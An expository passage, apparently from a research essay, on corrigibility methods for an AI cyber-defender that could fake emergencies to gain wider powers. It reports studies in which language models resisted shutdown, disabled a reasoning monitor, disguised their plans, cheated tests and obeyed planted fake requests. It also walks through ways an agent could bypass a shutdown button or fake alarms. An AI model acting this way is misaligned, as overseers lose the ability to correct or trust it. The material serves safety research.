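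But an agent that ignores changes to its actions also ignores harmful changes. In two further tests, the agents that left their off switch alone also drank whisky that made their later actions erratic, while the agents that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

### What a learning defender would need

An emergency grant fits this model if designers treat the normal limits as a filter. The defender can choose any action at any time, and the filter blocks the forbidden ones unless an emergency is declared. Once trained, a Q-learning defender would value every day as if nothing were blocked. It would therefore patch and prepare, like the defender with a switch for unlocking its own powers, and would have no reason to fake an alarm. It would still neglect to maintain the alarm, since maintenance would lose it a point for no benefit.

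The difficulty is the assumption that the agent tries every action in every state. To learn the value of inspecting private traffic on a quiet day, the defender would have to do so without a declaration, which the normal limits forbid. If it can inspect traffic only after a declaration, its table will contain high values only for days with a declaration. It then learns that an alarm leads to better days, and again has an incentive to fake one.

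A defender that learns from emergencies would therefore need a way to apply what it learns about an action during a declared emergency to days without one. It would also need experience using its wider powers on those days, either from practice grants at times it cannot influence or from work on a copy of the network. Its records would have to show both the action it chose and the action the filter allowed. If the designers also use compensation, they have to recalculate it whenever this experience changes the agent's estimates.

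Safe interruptibility leaves open how an agent should prepare for a change it can foresee. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people interrupt every night at 2 a.m. They would want the robot to arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm, but they think this might need a completely different solution. A defender that can see an attack coming faces much the same problem.

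### Whether an indifferent agent stays indifferent

An agent that can rewrite its own program might remove the compensation, a problem Armstrong considered in 2010. Let F be the operation that turns the original utility function u into the indifferent one, v = F(u). Applying F to v changes nothing, because F corrects a difference between two averages that is already zero in v. Any utility function that F leaves unchanged is indifferent to the chosen event. Armstrong argued that an agent with such a function would replace it only with another of the same kind, unless something made F itself a disadvantage. If the designers kept F in one central, easily checked piece of code, the agent would also find it hard to drop F unnoticed.

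Armstrong found this evident but warned that it is not automatically true. For example, another agent might threaten to blow up every AI whose utility function had this property. An AI could also keep F but defeat F's purpose by raising the utility of defection in worlds where the chosen event never happens, since F does not alter those worlds. Similarly, a defender could keep its compensation for declarations but start to value taking the wider powers without a declaration.

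In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, the participant who imagined the lottery called indifference "completely unstable". A player able to self-modify would destroy its indifference before the draw, to make sure it carried out the plan to die after losing. A defender under average compensation could similarly rewrite itself to sound the alarm on every poor day. If the rewriting took no effort, the defender would value this plan at 100 points, compared with 80 for honesty. Case-by-case compensation removes this motive.

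Case-by-case compensation is unstable for another reason. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete its corrective reward without gaining or losing any expected reward. When a declaration takes effect, the defender's payment is a constant, so the defender will use its powers in the same way with or without it. Its current utility function assigns 20 points to an attack whether or not the code for the payment survives. If the agent considers only the current emergency, saving a little computing time is enough reason to delete the code, and afterwards it will fake alarms.

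An agent that looks further ahead has a reason to keep the payment. It can predict that if it deletes the payment, it will waste 2 points a day on false alarms, which lowers the value of that future under its present utility function from 74 points a day to 72. This incentive is only as large as the effort that false alarms take.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a small repair. Instead of subtracting all the reward that the agent expects after the change, the designers subtract slightly less:

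C = V*(R) − (1 − ε) × V(R′).

With ε = 0.01, the defender keeps 1% of the best score it could get with wider powers, which is 0.9 points after a false alarm on a quiet day and 0.6 during an attack. It still won't fake alarms if ε is below about 0.025. Armstrong and O'Rourke expect the correction to be more stable and the agent's behaviour to stay the same, but prove neither.

The repair also depends on where the scale of scores starts. Adding 1,000 points to every score leaves the agent's ranking of outcomes unchanged, but 1% of its best quiet-day score is then 10.9 points, enough to make faking worthwhile. Designers can avoid this by reducing the whole correction by 1%, as Holtman did with the 90% correction, because the extra 1,000 points then cancel out.

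### Going around the button

An agent may also be able to leave the compensation in place but avoid the situation in which it applies. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* analyses this using a game between a person and an AI. The AI can take a safe path worth 1 point to the person or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the AI believes that the risky path is worth 2 + 52θ. It then takes that path whatever the person recommends.

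In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −50 × 0.05 = −2.5 to the person's expected score. No other case is worth more than 2, so the total is negative. Carey then adds a shutdown button on the risky path.

| Version of the game | What a faulty AI does | Best expected score for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Below 0 |
| The program forces the AI to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
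| Forced to obey, but a detour avoids the button | Takes the detour | Below 0 |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a sound AI also does | 0 |
| As above, with indifference, and the detour loses the AI a little | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| As above, with indifference, and the detour gains it a little | Takes the detour | Below 0 |

The last two versions use a deliberately naive reading of utility indifference, in which the AI's reward for shutting down equals what it would expect to receive if it carried on from the button. The AI is therefore indifferent to a press once it reaches the button, but not to whether it reaches the button. Carey thinks it is as realistic to assume that the AI would gain something by avoiding the button as that it would lose something, since it might find another use for the button's hardware or computing power. The detour can also represent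 removing the button or building a successor agent without one, so the same small gain would lead the AI to do either.

Designers could instead set the reward equal to what the AI would expect if it avoided shutdown. The AI would then be exactly indifferent, and often nothing would determine what it did. The person could break every tie, but the AI would then have to consult them whenever it could affect the chance of a shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey left the problem unresolved.

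For a defender, the detour is a way to use the wider powers without a declaration, perhaps with a stolen administrator's password. On a quiet day the password is worth the full 10 points, because the rule deducts nothing unless someone has declared an emergency. During an attack it is worth even more. A compensated agent values a declared attack at 20 points, but it can score 60 if it keeps the attack from being declared and uses the password. Compensation therefore needs strong access controls, and it gives the agent an extra reason to break them.

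### Holtman's agent

Holtman gives the fullest reply to these objections. Soares and colleagues found that their agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes this partly to their model, which places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it and the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or anything else can change it. The agent judges every possible future by the reward function it has now, including futures in which it has a different one.

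At the moment of the press, the agent receives the reward it could still have expected under the normal function, minus the reward it now expects under the shutdown function. Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like one with only the normal function before the press, and exactly like one with only the shutdown function afterwards. (The normal function here includes the penalty for being unable to perform after a press.) The proof has three conditions:

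- The agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact, and it chooses that action.
- The size of a reward does not depend on which of the functions the agent is running.
- Nothing else in the world behaves differently depending on which of them it is running.

If there is any chance that the shutdown button will be pressed, the agent also has a reason to protect the shutdown part of its reward function. The correction subtracts what an agent with an intact shutdown function would earn, so an agent with a damaged one would earn less than the amount subtracted. The same reasoning applies to a defender's behaviour in an emergency. Suppose a faulty update would lower the defender's score with wider powers during an attack from 60 to 50, while the rule still subtracted 60. A declared attack would then count as 50 − 60 + 20 = 10 instead of 20, so the defender has a reason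 to reject the update.

In the simulations, the agent refused changes to its reward function that would have altered its behaviour in a way that mattered, and was indifferent to other changes. It could also be bribed to delete its correction. A character called the Bribal Cat offered it extra petrol cars for doing so. The agent, which normally built 10 cars a step, refused 4 cars but accepted 6, and then lobbied to delay the button press. In some runs it foresaw the bribe and started lobbying before accepting it. When any change to the reward function carried a penalty of 10,000 points, the smallest bribe it would accept rose to 5,006 cars. The correction is therefore harder to remove than Armstrong and O'Rourke's remark suggests, but without the penalty the agent would give it up for fewer cars than it built in a single step.

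While trying to prove the result without the third condition, Holtman discovered *virtual self-sabotage*, in which the agent builds a machine that reads the agent's reward function and disrupts electric car production if it finds the pure shutdown function. The real agent never runs that function alone, so production continues. But the correction is calculated for an agent that does, so it subtracts too little. The real agent therefore gains when the button is pressed, and it lobbies to have it pressed sooner.

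Shielding the agent's hardware would help, but an agent with a faulty understanding of physics might build a detector that could never work, and its belief that the detector worked would be enough to cause the problem. Holtman's better solution changes the calculation so that the imagined agent looks the same from outside as the real one. This version needs only the first kind of condition, that the agent's reward function stays intact.

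Holtman concludes that the design resolves the major open points in the 2015 paper. For preserving the agent's behaviour after a button press, this is largely right, at least within the model. The answer to Carey's objection is weaker, because it relies on engineers to ensure that the agent never gains by pressing or disabling the button. Holtman thinks this is typically not very difficult, whereas Carey thought a small gain was just as likely as a small loss. The proof cannot settle this disagreement, because who is right depends on how people build the button and what else the agent could do with its parts.

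To preserve shutdown behaviour in any successor agent, Holtman relies on the agent's incentive to protect its reward function. For helpers that work on only part of a task, Holtman instead expects that advanced agents will usually want ones they can stop and redirect. Holtman also refers to a later paper in which an agent meets all the formal requirements but still lobbies for other reasons. In 2023, Carey and Everitt listed Holtman's work among the indifference methods and judged that no existing algorithm gave a system the right incentives across plausible toy examples.

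The simulated agent also predicts its world perfectly, so its payments are always correct. Holtman argues that the proofs extend to agents that learn, if their predictions are consistent enough at any given time. This fits Armstrong and O'Rourke's advice to use the agent's own estimates, but it doesn't make those estimates accurate. Holtman warns that an agent with an imperfect model of the world will look for actions whose value the model overestimates, unless its designers make it discount uncertain predictions. A defender's model is likely to be least accurate about the wider powers, because the defender has used them least.

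## Whether the method carries over to trained AI agents

Every version of indifference described so far starts from a utility function that designers can edit, but nobody writes one for a large language model. Companies train the model on text and then reward or correct its behaviour. This produces billions of numbers, and nobody can point to the one that holds the value of a quiet day. Designers can still build compensation into the training rewards. In a simulated network they know what each kind of day is worth, so they could give a defender 80 points instead of 90 after a false alarm. On a quiet day, a defender that faked an alarm would then earn 80 − 2 = 78 points and an honest one would earn 80, so training would favour honesty.

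It is not yet known whether trained models respond to incentives of this kind, and whether they apply what they learn in a simulation to real work. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments on shutdown.

### Shutdown experiments on language models

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish had thirteen models work through a list of maths problems, fetching each one by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

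Instructions made a large difference. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the message added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) notes that most models in the same experiment resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This is less reassuring, because an organisation would probably put its rules on emergency powers in the system prompt.

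Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the same setting in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They analysed Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that it also stopped resisting when the prompt explained that it was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it. A model with a strong drive to survive should have treated its replacement as a threat.

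A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* preferred another explanation. A model may recognise that staying on would help with many goals, but not find this compelling enough to override an explicit instruction. Another participant replied that the experiment gave little evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation, and was consistent with the narrower motive of avoiding shutdown to finish the current task.

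The narrower motive is enough to cause trouble with an emergency grant. If a defender has to clear suspicious traffic and keeps waiting for approval, its task gives it an incentive to remove the approval step. But the same experiments suggest a simple first safeguard, which is to tell the defender plainly that honesty about emergencies takes priority over its task.

Benavoli and colleagues formalize this kind of priority. Their agent ranks outcomes first by whether it obeyed the shutdown instruction and only then by how well it did its task, so no amount of success makes up for disobedience. If honesty about declarations came first in the same way, no number of extra points could make a false alarm worthwhile. Like any top-priority score, this could lead the defender to use unlimited resources to make a false declaration slightly less likely.

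Thorstad thinks the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues is weak evidence that people would struggle to shut down a dangerous AI. The models could do no significant harm by continuing to work, the researchers studied only one task, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4.

Thorstad also questions how far Thornley's First Theorem applies, since it concerns an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog with something disgusting in its mouth would rather eat it, but may prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares what people want has a further reason to comply. This argument applies to a defender when an official has just refused its request for wider powers. It helps less with a defender that fakes an alarm before anyone has considered whether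 to grant those powers.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which would show whether it came from the trusted operator. Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, making 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recordings of real developers working with an AI agent.

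In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had learned that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one scheduled shutdown but postponed it, explaining that it had finished its repair but not yet submitted it. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious, though few of the models that said this had checked the request's signature.

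Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without signatures. In separate tests, they hid fake shutdown requests in files and database results that the models read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
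| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without signatures, the models that most reliably obeyed real requests tended to obey fake ones too. Emergency declarations would have the same problem. A defender that believed unsigned declarations would start using its wider powers whenever an attacker planted one in a log file, while one that doubted them all would stay within its normal limits during real attacks. Signed declarations are therefore worth having whatever the defender's incentives are.

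One of the six requests announces an emergency, a failure of the company's live systems, but it takes powers away from the agent by ordering it to stop so that others can use its resources. Models that disobeyed usually questioned whether the request was authentic.

Agents have also overstepped their limits outside such tests. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

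These experiments measure whether the model obeys a message once it arrives. An emergency grant also depends on what the agent does beforehand to bring the message about. Hudson and Thornley have each developed a training method for this earlier stage.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* gives an agent a new goal and a free way to refuse updates, meaning changes to its goal or orders to shut down. Hudson's forum post *Defining corrigible and useful goals* compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. The new goal takes five steps to build:

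1. Split every action into two versions, one that refuses any update people send while the agent is acting and one that accepts it.
2. Calculate Q, the total future reward that the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused.
3. Reward both versions with Q, and add a small bonus, δ, to the version that accepts.
4. Make the agent consider only its immediate reward.
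5. Give the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before it carries the action out.

Suppose an agent could walk straight to its target, or first make a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Refusing shutdown, it expects 10 points from the direct route and 9 from the detour. Accepting shutdown on the direct route is worth only 4 under the original goal, because the agent may never arrive. With a bonus of 1, the new rewards are:

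| | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 11 |
| Detour | 9 | 10 |

The agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. The fourth step does not make it careless about the future, because Q already includes the future. The bonus also gives it no reason to provoke an update, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one comes. Its reward is fixed by the time it acts, so it gains nothing by tampering with the calculation. Hudson thinks utility indifference, by contrast, gives an agent a strong incentive to manipulate its own beliefs.

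Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until the first request for an update. The proof assumes that nothing else in the world reacts to which goal the agent has. The method also does not discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so loses it nothing, so the people who build the update system have to make sure that blocking them always has some downside for the agent.

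In Hudson's first experiment, small neural networks learned to cross a grid containing two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting the agent down. One tile represented an approved channel for shutdown requests and the other an unapproved one. The agent could disable either by pressing a button, but was meant to disable only the unapproved tile. Hudson trained each design 64 times. With both tiles active, agents with the transformed goal accepted an approved shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the tile's 90% shutdown rate. No other design exceeded 10%. Agents that had no way to refuse shutdown disabled the approved tile in 63% of runs.

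A second experiment rewarded agents for picking fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that gave the agent a policy of avoiding unripe fruit. In one environment, ordinary agents rejected 95% of these updates, while transformed agents accepted 98%. Giving agents a large reward for each update that took place worked almost as well, but those agents often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for supervised fruit and get the update. A defender given a bonus for each emergency it handled would have a similar reason to look for emergencies.

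Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time.

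This is encouraging because the models stopped avoiding shutdown without giving up their task. But Hudson changed only the prompt, so the models may have just followed a description of how they should treat shutdown, as Grok 4 did when its instructions were clear enough. The result is therefore weak evidence of what they would learn from the rewards themselves.

A commenter on Hudson's post doubted that the rewards would suit language models, because developers usually train these models by making successful responses more likely, not by estimating the value of every action. Hudson replied that it would be enough to estimate the agent's prospects before and after each action. Hudson agreed that models do not necessarily pursue reward, but argued that training would reinforce accepting updates either way.

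In this design, the free option lets the agent keep what an update would take away. An emergency declaration instead gives the agent wider powers, so the free option has to be a switch that turns those powers on. An organisation that would not risk such a switch on a live network could include one while training the defender on a copy, then remove it once the defender had learned to value each action as if it could unlock its powers at will. Hudson's proofs do not cover removing the switch, and a capable defender might notice that it was gone and look for another way to get the powers.

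The return to normal limits fits the method much better, because it does take something away. Without a correction, the defender would give up 2 points to plant traces of an intruder who has left, so that it could keep the powers longer. Under Hudson's method, officials would ask the defender to hand back the powers, and it could refuse. It would value every action as if it kept the powers, so reporting honestly and accepting would be worth 90 + δ, while planting traces and accepting would be worth 88 + δ. The defender would therefore have no reason to prolong the emergency. However, it must really be able to refuse, so the organisation would depend on the bonus to get the powers back.

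### Training an agent to ignore how long it runs

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, train agents to behave this way. They count an agent as preferring an option if it reliably chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

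In one of their grids, the agent has two moves before it shuts down, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets an extra move and can reach a coin worth 4. The researchers want it to press the button half the time and to collect the best available coin in either case. It plays the same grid many times and cannot remember its earlier choices. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin worth c is

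λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is how often the agent has already chosen the present length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The fraction c/m makes the best result at each length worth the same, so 4 out of 4 earns no more than 2 out of 2. The first factor penalises repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that always collects the maximum gets a reward of 1 in the first round. In the second round it gets about 0.95 for choosing the same length again and about 1.05 for choosing the other. It cannot remember its first choice, so it cannot alternate and does best by choosing at random. Thornley and others proved earlier that an agent with the highest expected reward chooses evenly between the lengths and does as well as possible at each.

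A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two kinds of small neural network and two language models. On new grids, the networks trained with the paper's method chose fairly randomly between lengths and collected 74% of the coin value available at the length they chose. Conventionally trained networks always chose the same length and collected 67% and 64%. The researchers suspect that random choice kept these agents from memorising the training grids.

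The language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were trained on 2,048 written choices. In one, a model writing a policy memo could keep the planned shutdown time and score 7 or 6, or ask for more time and score 10 or 8. Before training, Qwen chose the longer time with a probability of 99.5% and Llama with 79%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50% on new kinds of task, and the models almost never chose the lower-scoring option for a given shutdown time.

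Another test comes closer to the problem of emergency grants, because the models could give something up to change the odds of an event. One prompt concerned a speech for a mayor:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score changes the odds, while one that ignores how likely each length is leaves them alone, because changing them loses a point whichever length occurs. Training had covered only choices whose results were certain, yet it cut the average probability of changing the odds from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which changing the odds was the more likely choice fell from more than half for each model to 0.6% for Qwen and zero for Llama.

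This is better evidence than obedience to a prompt, because the models applied what they had learned to a kind of choice they had not trained on. Qwen also showed the predicted pattern in two further tests. It was nearly indifferent when it lost nothing by changing the odds, and it tended to change them when that raised its score at both lengths. Llama became reluctant to change the odds in those cases too, so it had probably learned a cruder rule against interfering. A probability of 23% to 30% is still high for an agent that makes many such decisions, and both models are small by the standards of 2026.

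*Corrigibility Transformation* criticises Thornley's approach for treating even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. The agent plans separately for each length of time it might run, and it plans for a long run as carefully as if it were certain to last that long. It may therefore prepare for what it would do if a shutdown command failed. Hudson also thinks the approach can reduce performance.

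Thorstad illustrates the second objection with a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either the authorities will jail you for not paying or they won't, and in both cases you would be better off having kept the money. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. An agent that plans separately for each length similarly ignores that its own actions can give it more time. In a grid where pressing the button leads to 1,000 coins instead of 4, the trained agent still presses it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning, and they plan to test ordinary performance. With a shutdown button, losing some performance may be acceptable if the agent leaves the button alone.

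Another gap is that a trained agent might create other agents. A reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that an agent indifferent to how long it runs before shutdown would still create helpers if they improved its results at every length of run. The reply argues that exact copies would share this indifference, and that the agent would not give up anything to hide its helpers, so people would probably notice them.

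An emergency grant need not change how long the agent runs, so the nearest equivalent is an agent with no preference between a day with a declaration and a day without one. Dividing by m would help, because a perfect quiet day would earn a reward of 1 under either set of limits, and the 10 extra points would no longer count. But the rest of the formula would reward the defender for declaring an emergency half the time whenever the choice lost it nothing. Choosing a shutdown time at random is harmless in a training exercise, but a defender that learned to raise false alarms at random would be dangerous, unless faking an emergency always lost it something.

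The trained defender might fake alarms even then. Suppose it gives a weight of 90% to days without a declaration and 10% to days with one, whatever it does. The first column of figures shows how it would value each action in the network example. The second column shows the values if the designers have also trained it to have no preference between days with an attack and days without, and it gives its 10% weight to declared attacks.

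| First action | No preference about declarations | No preference about declarations or attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the alarm alone | 78 | 78 |
| Try to fake an alarm | 78.5 | 76 |
| Install the device that follows bad news | 94.8 | 94 |
| Patch | 77 | 77 |
| Prepare | 78.5 | 78.5 |

In the first column, the defender gains by faking alarms because this adds quiet days to the days with a declaration. The average for days with a declaration rises from 60 to about 82.5, while the average for the other days falls only from 80 to 78. Comparing quiet days only with quiet days removes this gain, so the defender stops faking alarms, and it still prepares for attacks. Neither average nor case-by-case compensation achieved both in this example.

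However, the defender refuses to patch the network under either version, because patching makes attacks rarer and the defender ignores how often they happen. This is Thorstad's tax argument, where the lost performance is the attacks that the defender could have prevented. The defender also installs the bad-news device, for the same reason as under average compensation.

### A test with an emergency to declare

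None of these experiments lets an agent gain permissions by declaring an emergency. A suitable test could use a simulated network and an agent that needs approval for drastic actions. The agent would have some influence over the emergency alarm, perhaps by editing the logs that trigger it. In half the runs the alarm would give the agent wider powers, and in the other half it would only notify an official. Agents will raise some false alarms by mistake in both halves. If they raise more when the alarm gives them wider powers, they are responding to the grant.

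The researchers could then vary how much the agent loses by faking an alarm. With the scores in the network example, an agent that maximises expected utility without compensation fakes alarms every day unless the loss reaches 9 points. With exact case-by-case compensation, any loss is enough to stop it. If the number of false alarms hardly changes with the loss, expected utility is a poor description of the agent, and the theorems about compensation do not apply to it.

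Other choices would show what a trained agent had learned. An agent that behaved as if it received average compensation would install the bad-news device and refuse to patch. One that behaved as if compensated case by case would patch but let the alarm decay. A defender with an ordinary rule against false alarms might avoid both failures, which would be better than either formula predicts. The researchers would need to repeat these choices in kinds of emergency absent from the agent's training, such as a flood or a failing power grid.

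The test also has to look like real work, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges recognised tests much less often when the recordings came from real developers than from benchmarks. Researchers could adapt the developers' recordings by blocking an action the agent was about to take and adding a notice that declaring an emergency would unblock it.

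Tests would also need many runs. If an agent raised no false alarms in 3,000 independent trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a defender with a thousand opportunities a day would fake about one emergency a day.
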